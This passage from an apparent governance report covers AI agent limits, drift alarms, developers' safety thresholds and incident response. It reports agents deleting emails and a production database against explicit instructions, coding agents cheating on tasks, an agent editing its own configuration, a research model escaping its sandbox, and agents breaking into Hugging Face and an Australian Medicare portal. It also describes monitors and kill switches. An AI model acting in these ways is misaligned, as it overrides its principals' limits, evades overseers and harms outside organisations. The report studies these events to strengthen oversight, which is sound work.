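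A controlled experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes her account plausible. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b received a similar inbox and a nearly identical instruction. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five ways of telling the agent to continue, so they are not independent trials.

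Wang and colleagues also repeated the instruction right after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction is therefore only part of the problem, since a model can break a rule that is in its context.

Stronger models also lose rules during compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the software prompted the models to keep any constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Claude's task scores hardly depended on how early compaction happened, so a company that measured only performance would not have noticed the loss. However, the cheating the researchers observed began before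 the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the users' descriptions of what to build but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can reread the files it has built, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

### Written limits and enforced limits

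*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for limits that consist only of instructions to the model. The paper also describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access control, in which separate software decides whether to allow each request, would have stopped the deletion.

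Yue's agent could have done its job with permission to read her mailbox but not to delete anything. It would still have lost her instruction, but it would also still have produced a list of suggestions. According to Windows Central, the agent replied after the incident that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule, but that rule was also just text for the model to follow.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that putting an organisation's rules in the instructions cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, though the rate ranged from 25% to 85% between models. Violations persist partly because a model often can't see the facts a rule depends on. For example, an agent at a law firm might know that it mustn't send a client's documents to the other side, but be unable to tell from an email address which side its owner is on. A program that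 checks each address against the firm's list of cases could block the message.

Separate enforcement has drawbacks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes translating written instructions into formal rules that a program applies to every action. If the program hits an error, it blocks the action. Field tests showed that the rules could get in the way of useful work. The translation can also be wrong, because existing methods usually leave it to a language model with no guarantee that the result matches the original, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). An instruction like "Delete nothing important" is harder to turn into a rule than "Delete nothing without my approval", because somebody first has to define "important".

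Baracaldo accepts that some limits can only be soft. No program can reliably recognise flattery that feeds a user's delusions, so a developer has to rely on training and on other models that check the replies, and both sometimes fail.

Approval by a person is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, counts asking the user as a deterministic method of enforcement because the software always stops and waits, but the user may not read the request. Approving the deletion of 500 messages at five seconds each takes about 42 minutes, and most people would soon click without looking. It would be safer to let the agent move messages to a folder that empties after 30 days, which leaves time to reverse mistakes.

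### Limits on how a system may change

A deployer can also set limits on updates, and the most developed proposal comes from research on robots, where a bad update can injure someone. Nguyen and colleagues define an "admissible region", the set of changes that a self-improving humanoid robot may make from its current state. An update must pass four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. It must be small enough for people to detect and reverse any harm.
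2. It must work in a simulation before it reaches the physical robot.
3. It must not make the robot worse at any protected skill, such as avoiding people.
4. It must still match what the operator and users want.

The range of adjustments a robot may make shrinks when its predictions are uncertain. For example, a robot with a new gripper could at first make only small corrections to how it grasps things, and larger ones once it had more experience with the gripper. People can always pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts against change.

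The check on protected skills carries over well to software. If aₖ(z) is a system's score on protected behaviour k in state z, and z₀ is the baseline, the rule requires aₖ(zᵢ₊₁) ≥ aₖ(z₀) for every k after every update. If the protected behaviours in CERRE's hospital had included System C's record of catching deteriorating patients, System A's update would have broken this rule.

Under this rule, an update that caught 50 more emergencies but missed one of a protected kind would fail, so a hospital would have to choose its protected behaviours carefully. The rule is also untested in the field it comes from, as Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it. A simulation can also mislead if a worn joint makes the real robot behave differently from the simulated one.

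### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that strict limits always involve a trade-off in open-ended systems, which keep producing new ideas or behaviour indefinitely. They claim that improving any two of safety, speed (how fast the system produces new things) and novelty (how original those things are) necessarily makes the third worse. They conclude that developers should choose the balance openly for each use, allowing more exploration in games than in medical diagnosis. They also suggest a budget for how much a system may change from one step to the next.

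The paper argues for this trade-off but doesn't prove or measure it. Its main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public library of add-ons. This shows that security lagged behind growth in one case, but not that the lag was unavoidable.

Limited time for checking would explain the trade-off better. Suppose a hospital has 20 hours a week to check changes, and a routine change takes one hour and an unfamiliar one takes ten. Each week it can safely accept 20 routine changes or two unfamiliar ones. To accept more, it must skip checks, hire more people or find a quicker test. On this view, the trade-off is real at any given moment, but better testing can ease it.

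Sheth and colleagues also cite Yue's inbox as evidence that such agents are unpredictable. The evidence is weak because deleting old mail is an ordinary task for an email agent, and anyone who had tested the agent on a long session might have foreseen the failure.

### Whether deployers know enough to set limits

Yue called her error a "rookie mistake". In a column for Fortune, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asks what hope other people have if a safety director at Meta can't manage such an agent.

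Yue knew which action she wanted to prevent, but she overlooked how the software could lose her instruction. Most deployers are probably in the same position. A hospital knows which mistakes would harm its patients, and a law firm knows which documents must stay secret, but neither can be expected to know how an agent summarises its own history. They can still set limits that don't depend on this knowledge. If the online shop had let its agent pay only three refunds a day without a signature, the agent could still have paid the usual 12 a week, and staff would have seen the surplus on the first day, whatever its cause.

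*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that software enforces the safety limits developers set, while the limits end users write mostly remain plain text that the model has to obey. Setting the most reliable kinds of limit requires programmer or administrator rights. A small law firm with neither a programmer nor an administrator depends on what its vendor provides. Vendors could help by switching off irreversible actions by default and by labelling each setting to show whether software enforces it or it is only an instruction to the model.

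### General agents and limits based on purpose

A limit such as "use this only for recruitment" works for a hiring tool because the tool does little else. A general office agent does many kinds of work and can move into a sensitive use, as in CERRE's example of an agent that starts sorting job applicants unasked. If a manager asks an agent to find somebody for the Saturday shift, the agent might rank the staff by their attendance records. If it does this every week, it is helping to decide who gets paid work.

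The company could tell the agent not to make decisions about employees, but the agent might not recognise this task as such a decision. Blocking access to personnel files would work better, because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the request. The agent could then no longer help the HR department with routine letters, unless the company gave that department a separate agent with its own permissions. The agent could also learn from emails and calendars who was ill and who came in late. The company would have to restrict those too, but without them the agent would be of little use as an office assistant.

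## Setting the thresholds for intervention

An intervention threshold specifies a measure, a value, a responsible party and a required action. For example, a rule might require the head of customer service to switch off refunds at an online shop once its agent has paid 20 in a day.

A vendor's promise to "respond appropriately if accuracy falls significantly" specifies a measure, but not how large a fall counts, who will respond or what that person will do. The responsible party also needs the power to act. If only the vendor's engineers can switch off refunds, the shop has to name them in the threshold or ask for a switch of its own.

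### Risk, capability, drift and events

CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, could have thresholds of four kinds. The values are invented.

| Kind | Measure | Value | Responsible party | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Estimated malware requests fulfilled per day | 3 | Head of safety | Tighten the filters within 24 hours |
| Capability | Share of a private set of software flaws that CodeBot can exploit when testers push it | 20% | Chief executive, advised by the safety team | Restrict security features to vetted customers |
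| Drift | Evidence that more forbidden requests get through than at baseline | A score of 6.9 in a cumulative-sum test | Engineer on duty | Stop updates and run the full set of tests |
| Event | CodeBot edits its own instruction file | One occurrence | Security team | Suspend the session and inspect the edit |

Risk thresholds most closely track harm, which is what people care about. Suppose CodeBot receives 100 malware requests a day and fulfils 1% of them, or one a day. If a news story triples the number of requests, CodeBot will fulfil three a day and reach the limit, even though the model hasn't changed and would pass every drift test. Risk thresholds are difficult to apply because the company has to estimate how many malware requests arrive, including those it fails to recognise.

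A capability threshold avoids that estimate because it depends only on what the system can do. When a system reaches one, the safeguards chosen for a weaker system may no longer be enough, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Drift thresholds limit how far a system may move from its baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would automatically trigger a new evaluation when a system that learns in use moves too far from the tested version. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. The hard part is choosing what to measure, since a system's accuracy can stay close to the baseline while the requests it refuses change substantially.

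Event thresholds need no statistics. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A rule that alerted the owner to any edit the owner hadn't made would have caught it on the first night. But event thresholds cover only events that somebody thought to list, and they suit rare, serious events better than common ones. If a coding service suspended CodeBot after every insecure line of code, CodeBot would almost never be available.

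### A cumulative-sum test for forbidden requests

Suppose CodeBot's developer sends a fixed set of 100 forbidden requests every day to a copy of the system with learning switched off. At baseline, 1% get through. The developer decides that 3% is unacceptable, because CodeBot would reach its risk limit at that rate if it received 100 real malware requests a day.

An alarm set to sound on any day when three or more requests get through would go off about every two weeks with nothing wrong, because chance alone would produce that many on about 8% of days. A higher daily limit gives fewer false alarms but discards useful evidence, because the counts from a week of slightly bad days are never combined.

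A cumulative-sum test, a method the statistician E. S. Page devised for factory inspection in the 1950s, keeps a running score instead. Each result moves the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at a 3% failure rate than at 1%:

- When a request gets through, the score rises by ln(0.03/0.01) = ln 3, or about 1.10.
- When CodeBot refuses, the score falls by ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02.
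- The score never drops below zero, so months of good results can't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

It takes 54 refusals to cancel one failure's effect on the score. On a typical day at baseline, with one failure and 99 refusals, the score falls by about 0.9 or stays near zero. If the failure rate increases to 3%, a typical day has three failures and 97 refusals, and the score rises by about 1.3.

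The developer then chooses the score that triggers the alarm. A threshold of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tests between false alarms, which is 100 days at 100 tests a day. After a rise to 3%, the score gains an average of 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.013 per test, so it takes roughly 700 tests, or seven days, to reach 9.2. Lowering the threshold to ln(1,000), or about 6.9, shortens detection to about 525 tests but reduces the guaranteed average between false alarms to at least 1,000 tests, or 10 days.

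The guarantee is only a minimum, and a very cautious one here. If the true failure rate is still 1%, the chance that the score climbs to 9.2 after a first failure, before falling back to zero, is at most about 1 in 5,000. Each such attempt takes about 220 tests, including the wait for the first failure, so false alarms are on average more than a million tests apart.

| Alarm at | Tests to detect a rise to 3% | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Actual average at these rates |
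|---|---|---|---|
| ln(100) ≈ 4.6 | about 350 (3.5 days) | 100 tests (1 day) | over 10,000 tests (100 days) |
| ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 | about 525 (5 days) | 1,000 tests (10 days) | over 100,000 tests (almost 3 years) |
| ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 | about 700 (7 days) | 10,000 tests (100 days) | over 1 million tests (27 years) |

On the actual figures, 6.9 looks like a better alarm threshold for CodeBot than the highest option. A developer that looked only at the guarantee would probably choose the highest and wait two days longer than necessary. A simple rule that sounds the alarm when six or more of a day's requests get through would have a similar rate of false alarms, but would take about 12 days to detect the same rise.

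Larger failures show up much sooner. If 10% of requests began to get through, even the highest alarm would sound after about 100 tests, or one day. But a lasting rise to 1.5% might go unnoticed for months, because the score falls on average when the failure rate is below about 1.8%. The developer accepted this when it chose 3% as the rate worth detecting.

The baseline also has to be accurate. If the developer estimated it from ten failures in 1,000 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, the score would no longer tend to drift down, and alarms would come far more often than the table suggests, even though CodeBot hadn't changed.

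Sending the same 100 requests every day creates another problem, because the calculation assumes that the results are independent. If CodeBot answers almost identically each time, an update that breaks two more requests will produce the same three failures every day. The score would take a week to reach 9.2, but comparing individual answers, as the hospital could with its old scans, would reveal the two new failures on the first morning. The developer should therefore track the score and also compare individual answers.

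Seven days is also a long time for products like Composer, which can go through about 34 versions in a week. To detect the same rise within one five-hour cycle, Cursor would need about 700 tests per cycle, or about 3,400 a day.

### Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most powerful models set thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

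These thresholds are usually defined by a description rather than a number. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may be a poor guide to whether somebody could build a weapon.

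OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is sensible because if the company compared each model with whatever was already available, including its own previous model, every new one could appear to add little. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a baseline without generative AI. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains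 that this meant the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, sets thresholds for four kinds of system:

- systems that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
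- systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones
- systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research

For each, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

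### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

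In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

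On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written that it did not assess its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as meeting the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

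Acting on a forecast lets a developer intervene earlier, because evidence that research has accelerated arrives only after the faster research has produced better models. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously recognized such an acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Zinner points out that Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public.

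The required action was less clear. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy lists planned measures for this case, including logging all critical AI development work, having other AI systems search the logs for security threats, and publishing a risk report that an outside expert has reviewed. The policy's main table sets no deadline for these measures once the threshold is met.

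The policy also requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. It is unclear whether the November announcement meets that bar, because no risk report yet covers the models Anthropic based it on.

### What triggers a new evaluation

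Crossing a capability threshold triggers no response if nobody is testing at the time, so a framework also needs rules on when to test. Before February 2026, Anthropic's rule called for a comprehensive assessment when a new model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both quadruples it.

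The first version of the policy, from 2023, paired the fourfold rule with a sixfold safety buffer. Evaluations were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. A model that passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have some margin. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. The fourfold rule therefore set when to test, but the company couldn't show that this was early enough.

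In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the rule with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The main text of the current policy doesn't set a numerical threshold for either judgement.

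A calendar-based schedule allows larger jumps between assessments when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's illustrative ninefold gain a year, effective compute triples in six months, and at double that pace it grows ninefold. The old compute rule would have required a new assessment after about seven and a half months at the first pace and under four months at the second. Anthropic can still publish an analysis early, but only if it decides a model is significantly more capable.

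Under Measure 1.2 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points they define themselves. These can be based, for example, on time, training compute, stage of development, the number or type of users, computing time spent on answers, or the tools available to the model. Signatories must explain their choice of trigger points in their safety frameworks.

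A full risk assessment comes before release. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report on the model, with a new full assessment, if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples cover:

- a condition that the company had itself named in advance as undermining the justification
- a material change in capabilities, propensities or access, such as further training, new tools or more computing time
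- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- developments that make the earlier evaluations much less reliable

If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed. These triggers fit adaptation after release much better than a compute rule because they also cover changes in tools and use. Their weak point is the word "material", because a company that updates its model from user interactions every few hours must judge for itself whether each update counts.

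Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on capabilities and possibly on propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe any.

Triggers can also be tied to the stages a model passes through within a company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Such reviews work well for one-off steps, but a system that keeps learning after release has no later stage to enter, so it would never trigger another review.

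### Compute and perplexity as warning signs

Both a fourfold rule and the EU's one-third test can miss changes that come from notes, tools and private data, because these can change a system without further training. Anthropic's old policy partly allowed for this by counting six months of smaller improvements as a trigger.

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that a company knows the figure in advance and can hardly dispute it. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for tests, as long as a low figure isn't a reason to skip them. For a system that learns in use, the number of updates, new tools and new groups of users would be better triggers, and a company can count them all from its adaptation log.

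OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different measure. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for industry-wide standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

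Perplexity is more informative about a model than its training compute, but it has some of the same problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A measure of the model alone would also miss new tools or a growing memory. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify who would enforce the limits.

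### Slow drift and moving baselines

A drift limit fails if the company resets its baseline too often. Suppose the share of forbidden requests that get through to CodeBot starts at 1% and rises by a tenth every month, to 1.1%, then 1.21%. After a year it is 3.1%, above the unacceptable rate. If the developer re-estimated the baseline every month, it would be testing each time for a tripling of a rate that had grown by only a tenth, and the cumulative-sum score would stay low all year. With the original baseline, the score would start to climb in the seventh month and would usually raise an alarm by the ninth, before the rate passed 2.4%.

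A developer sometimes has good reasons to change the baseline, for example after deciding that CodeBot refused too many harmless requests. The developer can keep the original figures alongside the new ones and have somebody outside the product team approve the change.

Capability thresholds without a number have a similar weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's judgements on whether a model crosses a threshold as "a function of vibes". In one of its biology tests, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had still not reached the threshold for new biological weapons, and thezvi agreed, partly because no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But thezvi wants to know what figure would have been high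 enough, and doubts that the method would catch a decisive step in advance.

Anthropic could answer this by naming a range before each test. For example, it could say that it would treat the threshold as crossed at any feasibility score of 6 or above unless it published reasons not to. This would leave room for the judgement these tests require and show readers when the company was using it.

### Companies that rewrite their own limits

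A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the industry should do. The company argues that pausing alone while less careful developers carried on might make the world less safe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

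On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the automated research threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The timing is not evidence that Anthropic changed the policy to escape a duty, because it had concluded that its model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. However, outsiders cannot rule out that motive.

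Loosening a limit can look reasonable to the company that set it. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit because its staff were improving the tests. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The better tests were probably worth the three-day delay, but Anthropic could have kept the three-month limit and allowed short extensions with a published reason.

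Companies need to revise thresholds because they wrote the early ones for models that did not yet exist. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. Some revisions tighten the rules. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

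Publication helps outsiders see whether a revision loosens or tightens a threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but it doesn't stop them from rewriting a framework first. A simple safeguard would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose development began after the change. Deployers can solve the problem more easily by contract. For example, a hospital can write the thresholds for its diagnostic tool into the purchase contract, so that the vendor can't change them alone.

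### Alarms that people stop reading

Suppose a company checks 200 measures of CodeBot's behavior every day, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. That makes two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If CodeBot has a real problem once a month and the checks catch every one, only 12 of the year's 742 alarms are real, fewer than one in 60. Staff will soon learn to dismiss the alarms because nearly all of them are false.

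The easiest improvement is to remove alarms from measures that nobody would act on. If a team can't say what it would do when a measure passes its limit, that measure belongs in a report. Tests that accumulate evidence over several days also help. If all 200 measures used the cumulative-sum test with the highest alarm threshold and the same two failure rates, the company would see fewer than one false alarm in 50 days, but it would need 20,000 tests a day.

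The company can also use two levels, with software handling the lower one. When CodeBot's score passed 4.6, software could send 1,000 fresh requests and call the engineer only if 20 or more got through. If the true rate were still 1%, this would happen in about three in 1,000 checks. If the rate had risen to 3%, the check would miss the change about 2% of the time. The engineer would receive very few calls, and most would be worth answering.

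The action an alarm requires affects people's willingness to set a sensible threshold. If every alarm shut down a hospital's diagnostic tool, managers would push for a threshold so high that the alarm never sounded, and doctors would have reason to complain if it did. If the first alarm only stopped updates and required a second reading of each scan, the hospital would lose some time, but staff would have less reason to dispute the alarm.

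## What to do when unexpected behaviour appears

Alarms cover only what someone decided to measure. Emergent behaviour appears after release and is something nobody designed or tested for, so it often comes to light when a member of staff notices an odd case or a developer rereads old logs.

Suppose an ambulance service uses software that rates each emergency call from 1 (send an ambulance at once) to 4. The software keeps learning from operators' corrections. Few ambulances are free at night, so operators often move borderline calls from 1 to 2, and the software learns to rate night calls as less urgent. At release it rated 20 calls in 100 as 1, day and night. It still does by day, but for the past three weeks it has rated only 11 night calls in 100 as 1.

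### Emergent behaviour, known faults and misuse

A known fault is one the developer or deployer has already identified. For example, if the manual warns that the software misjudges calls in Polish, operators can rate those calls by hand. Misuse means that a person deliberately makes the system do something it shouldn't. For example, if a caller has learned which words get a rating of 1, the service can deal with that caller.

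With emergent behaviour, nobody knows at first how far the problem extends. The low ratings at night might also occur at weekends, or on any shift when ambulances are scarce. In the first hour the service may be unable to tell which of the three it faces. Assuming emergent behaviour is safer because it leads to a wider search. If the service wrongly assumed misuse and blocked one caller, the low ratings would continue.

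### Who acts at each step

| Step | Ambulance service (deployer) | Software company (developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An operator reports an odd rating; the duty manager compares day and night | Looks for the same pattern at other customers |
| Preserve evidence | Keeps the calls, ratings, corrections and version numbers | Copies the weights, memory and settings before changing anything |
| Contain | The duty manager has operators rate night calls by hand | The engineer on duty stops the learning for every customer |
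| Notify | Tells the developer the same day | Warns every other service that uses the software |
| Find the cause | Explains why operators changed ratings | Replays stored calls through saved versions |
| Roll back or repair | Tests the new or restored version on its own calls | Restores an earlier version or retrains |
| Report | Tells the developer and the authority about a serious incident | Reports to the authority within the legal deadline |
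| Resume | The medical director approves | The head of safety approves |

This order is a default. Copying the system comes before containment because a restart can wipe its working memory, but nobody should wait for a copy while callers are in danger. In this case the operators can start rating by hand while the engineer makes the copy. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also protects evidence after serious incidents with high-risk systems. Until the developer has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

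Stopping the software from learning is not enough to contain this problem, because it would keep using the low ratings it has already learned. The service also needs a way to work without the software before it can meet its duty to suspend use.

### Alerts and the authority to stop

Three incidents in 2026 tested parts of this sequence. They happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training, testing or using their own models, so no deployer was involved. The companies still had to notice the behaviour, stop it and tell people.

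On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access got round the restriction and contacted an outside chatbot while working on an ordinary research question. According to Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, the first outside reply came at 9:50, a top-priority alert followed at 10:02, and three minutes later a person confirmed that they were looking into it. The automatic stop did not work, and staff were confused about whether they should have ended the run. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

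Detection took 12 minutes, and another 152 passed before anyone stopped the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the rule covered this run, staff should have paused it by about 10:32.

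TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described the event as the failure of a kill switch. Teknofilo considers that description incomplete, because OpenAI's account also included human error. The difference matters for the repair, because a working switch doesn't help if the person on duty isn't sure they may use it. Detection was also less complete than the 12 minutes suggest. OpenAI's later review found that its monitoring had underrated other warning signs from the same run, in some cases because it treated an outside contact that returned nothing useful as a failed attempt.

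*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service OpenAI introduced in November for halting research jobs. Each job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room rejects the job's further requests, and within 35 seconds the model can no longer produce output for it. The delay exists because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the number of requests.

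CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop instruction arrives. With Control Room and the 30-minute rule, the September run would have ended about 43 minutes after the first outside reply instead of 164. If the monitoring system had ordered the stop itself, it would have ended in under 13 minutes. Even then, an agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in those 35 seconds. A program the agent has already started may also keep running, because Control Room cuts off only the model's output.

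Automatic stops interrupt harmless work when the alert is false. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes. Monitoring also takes a lot of extra computing power, and Help Net Security gives an estimate of 20% on top of what the monitored models use to produce output. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier intervention, in which a classifier detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

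One remedy for the confusion of 20 September is to let the person on duty stop a system alone but require a second person's approval to keep it running after a serious alert. If Control Room fails, it denies every request, which is a sensible default for research. For the ambulance service, this default would be safe only if operators could take over at once, because people can also die when a system stops rating calls.

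### Telling the people affected

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the access in a review of its models' behaviour that it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company could have found it at any point between July and 10 September, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow notification.

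OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that the impact was relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and objected to the delay. Both positions are reasonable. The impact was small partly by luck, because the portal held no personal records, and the government couldn't check OpenAI's assessment until it knew about the incident.

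The notice went by email to a general contact address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Services Australia then took five days to tell the national cyber security agency. Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα* reports that Albanese also called this way of giving notice unacceptable. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the government. A developer and its customers can exchange emergency contacts in their contract, but an agent that reaches other people's websites can affect organisations that have no contract with the developer. In that case, the developer could notify both the site's owner and the national cyber security agency, and keep trying until a person confirms receipt.

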